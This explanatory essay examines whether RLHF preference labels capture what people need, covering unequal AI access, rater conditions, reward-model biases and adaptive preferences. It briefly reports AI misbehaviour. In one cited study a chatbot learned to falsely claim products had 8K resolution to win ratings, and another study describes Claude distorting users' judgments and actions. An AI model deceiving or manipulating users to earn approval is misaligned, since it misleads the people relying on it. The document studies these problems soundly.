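Developers can also learn from ordinary users' feedback, such as marking an answer as good or bad. Only people who use a system can give this feedback, and use is unequal. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. In the second quarter, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, with 18.8% worldwide, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened in percentage points, but the North's rate remained about 1.8 times the South's.

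The second-quarter figures together imply that the North has about 21% of the world's working-age people and 32% of its AI users. Suppose everyone in the North preferred answer A by a gap of 1 and everyone in the South preferred B by the same gap. A reward model trained on the same amount of feedback from every working-age person would favor B by 0.56. One trained on the same amount from every AI user would favor B by 0.34. The imbalance would weaken the South's influence without reversing the result, so it is much milder than the 90-to-10 split among raters in the earlier example.

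Counting users probably understates the inequality, because some people use AI far more than others. In its data on Claude use, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per working-age person. The Decoder reports that in a later edition of the data, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

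Users in poorer countries also differ from the rest of the population. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework made up the largest share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest incomes, and that early users there tend to be students or technical specialists. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, used Anthropic's data to estimate the labor costs that AI saves. In developing economies, virtually all of the estimated savings came from a small group of professional occupations. A developer could therefore collect plenty of feedback from a poor country and still hear from almost none of its farmers or street vendors.

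Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after accounting for national income and internet access. Someone who gets poor answers in their own language has less reason to keep using the system, and so less chance to provide the feedback that might improve it. This would be a feedback loop like the one in policing, although we can't tell from the usage figures alone whether it is happening.

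The country figures are estimates. Microsoft starts with anonymized data from its own products, then adjusts for people's access to devices and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the results are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. More importantly, the figures measure who uses AI, not who rates its answers or how much weight developers give those ratings. People who don't use AI are presumably missing from user feedback, but how much this affects any reward model is unknown.

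### Pay, speed and distressing material

A rater can be well represented in the data and still record something other than a considered judgment.

In Wilson and colleagues' survey, the most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $540. About half of the workers worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers (89 of 134) saw graphic content at work, 60 of them every day, and those who saw more of it were not paid more. Wilson and colleagues also cite studies of annotation centers, where managers continuously measure speed, volume and accuracy and expect workers to meet daily targets. Other studies they cite found intrusive surveillance in India and Madagascar, and unpaid work and unstable incomes on websites that offer small tasks.

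These figures cover many kinds of data work and don't separate out the 33 Kenyan workers who verified preferences. Most of the Kenyan workers labeled data, and half moderated content. The survey is evidence that conditions were poor, but the researchers didn't examine the workers' labels, so it doesn't show whether their judgments were also poor.

Time pressure may lead raters to rely on what they can see at a glance. Even a slight tendency to do this could matter, because reward models can exaggerate small patterns in their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a structured format, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

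The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness. They compared the majority view of three human judges with the choices of four reward models trained on that dataset. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the judges more than half the time. Across the five features tested, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

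The results from Bharadwaj and colleagues are direct evidence that reward models can rely on superficial features more than people do, and the skewed training labels are a likely cause. But the study did not examine the raters' working conditions. Unhurried raters may also like lists, and the judges and the reward models largely agreed about lists.

### Could a rater's distress change what a model learns?

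Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' conditions could affect their feedback through a "rater state shift", a lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control that results from working conditions and wider pressures. Strain from reviewing violent material might carry over to comparing answers if the same people do both jobs. Comparing answers might also cause strain when users have written about abuse or suicide.

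The effect would survive averaging over many labels if strain pushed most raters in the same direction. Let p be the share of labels that would favor an answer without strain, f the fraction of labels that raters record under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the chance of choosing the answer. The recorded share is then

p + f × δ

Suppose 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the answer. If raters would otherwise be evenly divided, the share of labels favoring the answer rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12. With the same penalty as in the earlier example (λ = 0.25), a system that had written the answer half the time would write it 62% of the time.

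Shared conditions would also make such a shift harder to measure. Workers employed by the same contractor may react alike, so each additional rater adds less new information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes an estimate of the average bias much less precise, although it doesn't make the bias itself larger.

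All of these inputs are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They state that nobody has measured the correlation among such raters and that the size of any effect in real systems is unknown. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns content moderation and safety labeling, not comparisons of answers.

They predict that raters under strain will increasingly favor replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without reservation and delay practical advice. A model trained on those raters' labels should show this style mainly when users write about distress or loneliness, and show little of it when they ask neutral questions. On distressing topics, it should offer more validation relative to redirection and differ most from models trained with other raters' labels. In borderline cases, such as when a user mentions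 suicidal thoughts, it should be more likely to respond supportively than to give a standard refusal.

Outsiders can test the predictions about models by sending the same requests to several of them, but the results would be hard to interpret because a company may design its product to be comforting. The prediction about raters is more informative, but testing it requires records that only companies and their contractors have. With raters' identities and the time of each label, an auditor could check whether preferences drift during a shift or after a run of disturbing requests. If preferences stayed stable once the auditor accounted for the topic, the model version and changes to the written criteria, the hypothesis would be weaker. Even a clear drift would not prove that distress was the cause, since the tasks might have changed too. A company could settle whether it was by randomly assigning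 disturbing material among raters who already handle it.

### Whose opinions do reward models favor?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models did not agree best with educated people, which suggests that reward models do not simply absorb the views of educated raters. The study used 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys on topics such as science, politics and personal relationships. For each question, it converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into shares that added up to 100%, then compared them with the shares of people in 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer.

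The reward models consistently matched some groups better than others, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, but it was 0.91 for income groups and 0.42 for education groups.

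These results count against the idea that reward models always favor the better-off, but they don't show that the models serve poorer people well. A reward model's scores can match a group's survey answers without favoring the replies that would help a member of that group. The method may also favor groups whose members disagree among themselves. If a reward model scores every option similarly, its shares will be nearly equal and will resemble the answers of a divided group more than those of a united one.

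Some of a reward model's preferences predate any rater's involvement, because developers normally build it from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models based on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom," even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference labels.

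Gemma-based reward models generally favored words about relationships, while Llama-based ones favored words about individual achievement. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models. When they trained their own reward models with the same labels and settings for both families, the difference was surprisingly durable.

A gap between groups in a reward model is not enough to show that its raters were unrepresentative. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would have to start from the same language model and change only the raters. Elle's survey comparison did not do this, so the link between the raters' backgrounds and the models' opinions remains an inference.

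### African American English

Dialect provides a more direct test of whether a reward model works equally well for different groups. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They automatically converted the requests and answers into African American English, then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer a higher score.

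All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English than in mainstream English, by 4 percentage points on average and up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when it was in African American English. The models also tended to give higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English.

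The automatic conversion may explain part of this. In an earlier study, speakers of African American English judged that the output of one of the system's two components preserved meaning well but sounded only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues got mixed results when they compared scores for 2,365 human-written pairs of texts, which had no preferred or rejected answers. Six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference.

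*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no uniform penalty for African American English. The study gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in that dialect and in standard English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models favored standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for problems about logic and planning.

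The two studies don't contradict each other on accuracy. Elle measured whether a dialect raised or lowered the score of a correct answer, while Mire and colleagues measured whether a model could pick the better of two answers. Together, they suggest that reward models are somewhat less reliable in African American English, but not that the models consistently score it lower.

Mire and colleagues found that African American English was underrepresented in the datasets used to train reward models, and suggested that this may partly explain the loss of accuracy. They did not test this by training a model on more balanced data. Elle found that nine language models were worse at predicting African American English than standard English even before feedback training, so at least some of the disadvantage starts earlier.

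A reward model's preference for replies in mainstream English may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than one that used standard English. Some people may want a system that understands their dialect without imitating it, and developers can find this out only by asking them.

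### Unequal access or ordinary disagreement?

Even if everyone had the same chance to give feedback, people would disagree about answers, and a single reward model would serve some of them badly. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this on two research datasets by comparing people with common preferences to people with rare ones. The table shows how often a standard reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

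| Dataset | Common preferences | Rare preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| DSP | 78.8% | 31.5% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so 31.5% means that the model usually favored the answer that people with rare preferences had rejected. The Bradley–Terry example shows how this can happen. A reward model that learns a gap of 0.78 in favor of A will predict A for everybody, which is right for 73% of the choices by people in the first half but only 27% of the choices by people in the second.

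Zhao and colleagues grouped people by how common their preferences were in the data, not by race, income or country. A preference may be rare in the data because few people have it, which is ordinary disagreement, or because few of the people who have it became raters, which is unequal access.

The labels alone cannot distinguish them. At least three different situations would lead raters to prefer A 68.5% of the time:

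- The people affected are evenly divided, but 90% of the raters come from the half that prefers A.
- 90% of the people affected prefer A by a gap of 1, 10% prefer B by the same gap, and the raters represent them accurately.
- Everyone prefers A by a gap of 0.78, and individual choices vary by chance.

If some raters usually choose A and others usually choose B, a developer who knows which labels came from the same person can rule out the last explanation. To choose between the first two, the developer also needs to know who the system affects and how those people's preferences differ from the raters'. The same difficulty arises with medical bills.

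The two problems call for different responses. If access was unequal, giving more weight to the missing half could bring the learned gap back to zero. If the raters were representative, the same change would give a 10% minority as much influence as the other 90%. The developer might instead train a personalized model, which gives different scores for different people. Neither approach would help if people with few options had already lowered their expectations, because even representative raters would then record preferences adapted to those limits.

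## What does feedback reveal about people who have learned to expect little?

Feedback from people who expect little shows which of their familiar options they would choose, but it may reveal almost nothing about what would help them most. Someone who has always had poor medical care may be satisfied with more of it, and someone who has never won a dispute with an official may prefer advice on living with a decision to advice on challenging it. Preferences that have adjusted to a person's limited options are called adaptive preferences, and they would distort feedback even if everyone affected by an AI system gave it. But adapting can be sensible, and outsiders who try to correct for it may only impose their own tastes.

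### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) used the story to challenge utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them, so its lack of desire cannot justify its exclusion. The preface to the 2016 edition adds that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so wants could not guide the choice between policies.

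As the philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development*, Elster's definition covers only people who once wanted something and stopped wanting it through a process they neither chose nor noticed. It leaves out people who learned something new and people who deliberately trained themselves to want less. One clue that a preference came from adaptation rather than learning is that it reverses when circumstances change. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving there, has probably adapted to each place, since a preference based on learning usually survives a move.

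### People who do not complain

In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Cambridge lectures, the economist Amartya Sen argued that poor and powerless people who have been deprived for most of their lives limit their desires to what they can get, because wanting more would only disappoint them. They may still value what they have stopped hoping for. A destitute person may have "the courage to desire little," and satisfying that small desire doesn't mean the person's life is going well.

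Nussbaum describes several such cases from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest or spend energy being upset, because she thought nothing could change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program encouraged them to question their situation, they had apparently not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterward they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to go back to their old way of life.

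Unlike Elster's fox, many of these women had never wanted the thing they lacked. Sen's version of the idea includes such lifelong habits, but he applies it only to basic goods such as health and nutrition.

Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent," compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were generally worse off in health and nutrition, so she and Sen conclude that the women had come to accept their deprivation. The comparison relies on what was known about widows in general rather than on medical examinations of the people surveyed. Nussbaum adds that the men's answers may also be distorted, since people used to being looked after may complain more when the care stops.

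### Why a representative sample would not help

Suppose people whose benefits have been stopped ask an AI system what to do. Answer A explains how to appeal, and answer B offers sympathy and tips for managing on less money. Half are used to getting results from officials and prefer A by a reward gap of 1, so they choose it 73.1% of the time. The other half have learned to expect nothing and prefer B by the same gap. If they had ever received proper help with an appeal, they too would prefer A by the same gap.

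If everyone supplies the same amount of feedback, each answer wins half the comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of zero between them. The gap would be 1 in favor of A if everyone had experienced proper help. The labels still reflect past access, as low medical bills do, even though the sample represents everyone equally.

The usual remedy for unrepresentative raters would make this worse. If the developer increased the weight of the low-expectation half from 50% to 70%, A would win only

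0.3 × 73.1% + 0.7 × 26.9% = 40.8%

of the comparisons, and the reward model would favor B by 0.37. The people whom the developer meant to help would become less likely to hear about appeals.

### Two people who buy the same service

Sen warned that economists who treat choices as a measure of well-being confuse choosing with benefiting. Even a sensible choice reveals only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others available. In symbols, if a person chooses c from a set of options M, then

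value of c ≥ value of x, for every x in M

and the choice provides no information about anything outside M.

Suppose a clinic charges $10 for a phone consultation and $60 for a visit to a doctor. Maria likes the phone service because it is quick. Ruth would benefit much more from a visit but cannot afford one.

| | Maria | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $100 | $15 |
| Value of a phone consultation (out of 10) | 8 | 3 |
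| Value of a visit (out of 10) | 6 | 9 |
| Affordable options | Phone, visit or nothing | Phone or nothing |
| Choice | Phone | Phone |

The clinic's records show two people buying the same service. A model built on the assumption that both could have bought either service will predict that both prefer the phone. If the clinic then makes everything free and uses the model to book appointments, Maria gets the service she likes best, while Ruth gets one worth 3 to her instead of one worth 9.

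So far, Ruth wants a visit but can't afford one, and the clinic could discover this by asking her or by lowering the price. But suppose she has never seen a doctor and has come to believe that doctors don't bother with people like her. If the clinic asks, she rates a visit at 2. She still chooses the phone when visits are free, so her answers and choices now look just like Maria's. She would rate a visit at 9 only after she had experienced a few good ones.

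People comparing two AI answers can choose either one however little money they have, but only from the answers they are shown. If someone with a toothache and no money for a dentist sees two replies that both recommend painkillers, their choice may show which reply is clearer, but not whether they would have preferred one that mentioned a free dental clinic.

### Behavior alone does not reveal wants

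Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all the person's good reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π:

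p(R) = π

For any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Even an observer who knew exactly what Ruth would do in every situation could explain it in at least three ways:

- Ruth wants to do what she does, and always acts on her wants.
- She wants the opposite, and always does the thing that serves her wants worst.
- She wants nothing, and acts out of pure habit.

The last two explanations are absurd, but they predict her behavior as well as the first. Scientists often settle such questions by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each explanation, and found that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they consist of only a description of the behavior and a trivial rule. A realistic explanation is longer because it includes both a person's wants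 and their particular mistakes. Reversing both the wants and the planning gives an opposite explanation of about the same length. These conclusions depend on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one.

Whatever an AI system does for the person, some set of wants that fits the observed behavior would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss. To do better, the system needs what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about the person's wants or reasoning. It cannot get these from observation alone.

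People constantly make assumptions about how others' choices relate to what they value, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational. Reward models also rely on such an assumption, the Bradley–Terry formula's premise that raters tend to choose the answer they value more and that their departures from this are random. But learning to expect little pushes people with similar histories in the same direction, so the departures it causes are not random.

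*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests the better assumption that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. This might rule out the absurd explanations of Ruth's behavior, and it would help with hurried mistakes. It is less useful for adaptive preferences, which may not involve any mistake in reasoning. Jayamma arguably made good use of limited attention when she stopped thinking about wages she couldn't change.

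### The argument in AI research

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects to building AI that simply follows the preferences people reveal through their behavior. One objection, which cites Sen, is that people may have adaptive preferences, wanting less because they wrongly believe they are entitled to no more. An AI system that responded to those preferences could therefore act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination."

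AI could instead follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. But nobody can observe those preferences, so developers would have to correct people's actual preferences themselves. Gabriel sees more promise in people's objective interests, such as health, shelter, education and social relationships, because people agree more widely about these. Interests alone don't determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's, so Gabriel concludes that AI also needs moral principles, chosen through a process that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

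Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that better information would solve the problem. When someone's preferences change because they learn a fact, there is more reason to follow the new preferences. But if the change comes from living under oppression, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are automatically better informed. The researchers instead recommend training AI to meet standards that the people affected would negotiate for its role, such as the standards of a good assistant.

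Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves. This weakens the case against preference labels, because a rater who expects little from officials can still recognize that a clear explanation of how to appeal is more helpful than sympathy. The worry about adaptation is therefore stronger for ordinary users, who rate answers to their own questions, than for paid raters who follow written criteria. It still applies to paid raters, because their idea of a helpful answer may depend on what they think is achievable.

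More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sketch a mathematical model in which each exchange with an AI system can change the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences. The system's objective is to improve the person's well-being within several limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, allows only a small amount of regret when the whole course of events is evaluated by the preferences the person has at the end.

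This test should catch a system that encourages habits people later regret. It could miss adaptation, because people who have lowered their hopes to fit a system may feel no regret. Kanwal and Tran's other limits, which include protection from manipulation, might catch some of these cases, but people can lower their hopes without being manipulated. An earlier, stricter proposal by Carroll and colleagues would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran expect that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing.

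Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which recommendation systems narrowed what people saw and chose without making them more satisfied. AI assistants could create a similar feedback loop. If people with low expectations reward modest answers, they will receive more of them and have less chance to discover anything better. For now this is a prediction. Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make philosophical arguments instead of measuring adaptation in anyone's feedback.

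### Who may overrule a preference?

Adapting to one's limits is often reasonable, and Nussbaum criticizes Elster for being too suspicious of it. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and most people who dream of becoming opera singers or basketball stars settle for something they can do. Few of them would be better off if they had kept longing for what they gave up.

Nussbaum distinguishes these people from Jayamma by what they gave up. She holds that everyone has a right to basic goods such as adequate food, physical safety and equal treatment, but not to be an opera star. Her account therefore depends on a list of goods that people are owed, and critics ask who is entitled to write it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, calls the account perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a particular view of what makes a life good.

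Many people also find it disrespectful to discount an adult's stated wishes, especially if only poor people's wishes are discounted. Nussbaum agrees that what people want should count. But she argues that governments should guarantee opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. A woman with access to a health visitor can still send the visitor away. Nussbaum also points out that colonized people have used the idea themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru wrote from a British prison that Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant."

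Nussbaum's answer works well when a new option leaves the old ones in place, as when an AI mentions an appeal and still offers sympathy. It works less well when the new option competes with an old one, as when a user wants a short reply and the developer decides that a longer one would be better for them.

Another objection is that outsiders cannot tell who has adapted. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage but never thought the abuse was acceptable, so anyone who inferred from her behavior that she was content would have been wrong. Ruth's preferences weren't distorted either when she knew the value of a visit but had only $15. Calling preferences distorted in such cases blames the person for a lack of options. People with few options may also know things that outsiders don't. Someone who prefers tips on managing without benefits may have seen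 every neighbor's appeal fail, and an answer that recommends appealing could waste their time.

### What would count as evidence

Health research offers the closest tests, because researchers can compare what people report with another measure of illness. Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading." According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier people in Indian surveys tend to report more illness than poorer people, although life expectancy and death rates indicate that poorer people are less healthy. But Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated, as one would expect if people report their health fairly accurately.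 Low expectations evidently don't always hide illness among disadvantaged people.

Comparing reports with measurements for the same people is more informative. Onur and Velamuri (2018) did this for high blood pressure and lung disease in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* and found that self-reports greatly understated both. But this may have little to do with expectations, since people often cannot feel high blood pressure and learn about it only from a test. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) used objective indicators of disability and illness to study how groups differ in rating their own health, and found that the region where women lived generally affected how they perceived their health. That fits Sen's argument better, although regions differ in many ways besides deprivation.

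No medical test can establish which AI answer a person would prefer if they had better options, but researchers could change the options. They might recruit people who have had good access to legal help and people who have had little, and ask everyone to compare answers like A and B. They would then give a randomly chosen half of each group real help with an appeal, and later ask everyone to compare similar answers.

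If the help moved people with little past access toward A much more than it moved the others, their first choices probably reflected low expectations. If they still preferred B after receiving good help, that would be evidence of taste or of sound knowledge about their own circumstances. If both groups shifted by a similar amount, that would suggest the experience was informative for everyone.

The researchers would also need to repeat the questions months after the help had ended, because people can adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones, as Elster's comparison of city and country suggests. A preference for A that lasted would look more like learning. One that faded after the help ended would be harder to interpret, because it might have been a temporary adjustment, or people might have concluded, correctly, that an appeal was hopeless without the help.

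## Can preference labels be repaired as medical labels were?

Preference labels can be only partly repaired in the way medical labels were. The company that repaired the health cost algorithm had diagnoses as well as bills in its data, so it could add a second measure of need to the label. A preference label usually comes with a request, two answers and a choice, and nothing in that record shows which answer helped the user more. Developers can change whose choices they collect and how they combine them, but they need outside evidence to learn whether those choices reflect what people need, and unequal access affects most of that evidence too.

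### What could play the part of a diagnosis?

The most direct candidate is whether the AI system solved the user's problem, which can differ from whether the user was pleased. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people independently rate 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks for simulated users. They scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether a user would return. The raters largely agreed with one another, but none of the five scores correlated more strongly than 0.17 with whether the agent had completed the task.

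Advice about what to do when benefits stop is harder for a computer to check than whether an agent made a booking. A developer could record whether the user's appeal succeeded. But a user who cannot get to the hearing may lose even after excellent advice, and a user who never appeals leaves no result to record. Outcome labels would therefore bring back both unequal access and selective labels.

Another option is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that knew each product's features and a simulated customer, played by a language model, that did not. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. Training on feedback given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero. The chatbot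 had learned, for example, to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training on feedback given after the customer saw the outcome of the purchase raised both satisfaction and the score. Delayed feedback also did better in a study with human participants.

However, hindsight covers only the option a person took. Someone who followed tips on managing without benefits would learn how that went, but not what an appeal would have achieved. A simulation could supply the missing outcome if it correctly represented the obstacles that person faces, but those obstacles are probably least well documented for people with little access to resources.

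Regret can reveal mistakes in some choices that pleased people at the time, though it would miss many adaptive preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were below average when Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgments or actions. Some users, for instance, regretted sending messages it had drafted.

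Low expectations may also inflate satisfaction directly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), changes in 162 participants' impressions of a model were associated with whether it had met their expectations (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales), but not with how well it had performed (−0.01 and 0.11). Liking a system may also make people more inclined to report that it met their expectations, which could explain part of the association.

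Experts can catch errors that users miss. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers questions such as what to do about a partner who tracks one's phone. Participants rated how confident they would be in following AI answers and how difficult they would find it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered imperfect. Participants often disagreed with one another, however, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Expert review is probably the closest equivalent to a laboratory test, but experts can miss things too. For example, a lawyer whose clients could all afford to appeal may overrate appeals for people who can't.

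### Correcting who gives feedback

The simplest repair is to give underrepresented raters more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses a standard formula from survey research:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the raters

In the earlier example, half of the people affected supplied 90% of the labels. Each of their labels gets a weight of 0.56, each label from the other half gets a weight of 5, and the learned gap returns to zero. The weighting reduces precision, because 1,000 labels with these weights carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. If a group has no raters, the formula divides by zero, and the developer has to recruit raters from that group.

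*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared weighting people's choices with selecting whose choices to use. The researchers started with 1,394 people who had rated AI answers for PRISM, a public dataset. A lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies selected a panel of 145 of them to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The researchers trained one version of a language model on the panel's choices, another on everyone's choices weighted by each person's chance of selection, and a third on everyone's choices unweighted. An AI judge compared the versions' answers to 3,000 questions, using principles that a representative group of US adults had helped write. The panel version beat the unweighted version 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version did so 52.0% of the time.

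These results favor representative feedback, but the difference between the two figures is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting has the same objective as the panel method averaged over many lotteries. They drew only one panel, so part of its advantage may come from a lucky draw or from training on fewer people. The panel also matched the United States only on seven chosen characteristics, which did not include income, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the country.

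Neither method changes what a rater records, so reweighting can still backfire when low expectations have shaped the labels, as in the appeals example.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A single reward model can average out a minority's preferences, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Training a separate reward model for each group can avoid this, but the usual groupings may predict opinion poorly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because the requests themselves differed so much.

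*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward models without dividing raters into groups. For any two answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one should match the share of raters who do. If 68.5% of raters choose A, models with 68.5% of the total weight should score A higher. A system can then show several answers, use the model that best fits the user, or vary its answers in proportion to those shares. The set can stay small because the number of models required grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the average squared error the developer will accept.

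The method preserves the split among raters, which may differ from the split among the people affected. In the example with 90% of raters from one half, the models would split 68.5 to 31.5, when the correct split is even. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop "outlier" reward models, which disagree unusually often with the raters, without losing much accuracy. Dropping them protects users from extreme views, but a view can look extreme only because few of the people who hold it became raters.

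### Choosing whom to ask next

Human feedback is expensive, so researchers often have an AI model guess a person's preferences from a description of that person. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method for deciding whom to ask when a developer can afford only some human labels.

They score the quality of each person's labels, U, as 1 minus the average squared error, treating a label from the person as free of error. The value of asking person i another question is roughly proportional to

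expected error removed × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer can raise the weight wᵢ for people the system is especially meant to serve. The parameter ρ sets how much priority goes to people whose labels are currently poor. If ρ is 1, they get no priority. If ρ is −5, a question to someone with a U of 0.75 counts 59% more than an equally informative question to someone with a U of 0.85. The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget runs out.

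The researchers trained language models on the preferences of invented characters, whose true answers they already had. They used true answers for 20% of the comparisons and AI guesses for the rest. Replacing every guess with a true answer would improve predictions of the characters' choices. The researchers' method achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement, while the best rival method achieved 50% to 59%. The absolute difference between the two methods was small, about half a percentage point or less.

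When the researchers gave one group priority by doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the characters, with ρ left at 1, the group's label quality rose by 9 to 10 points. But the group took up more than a third of the questions, and label quality fell both on average and among the worst-served characters. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced these losses but also the group's gain.

A more serious problem is that the method has to estimate errors before collecting any answers. It compares the first AI model's prediction with the average prediction of three others. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers answer A and the others average 30%. The estimated error is 0.57, so the method is likely to select that person. If all four models give 90% but the true chance is 30%, the estimate is only 0.09, and the method will probably select someone else. Such shared errors seem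 most likely for people who rarely appear in the text that all the models were trained on.

### Stating whose welfare counts

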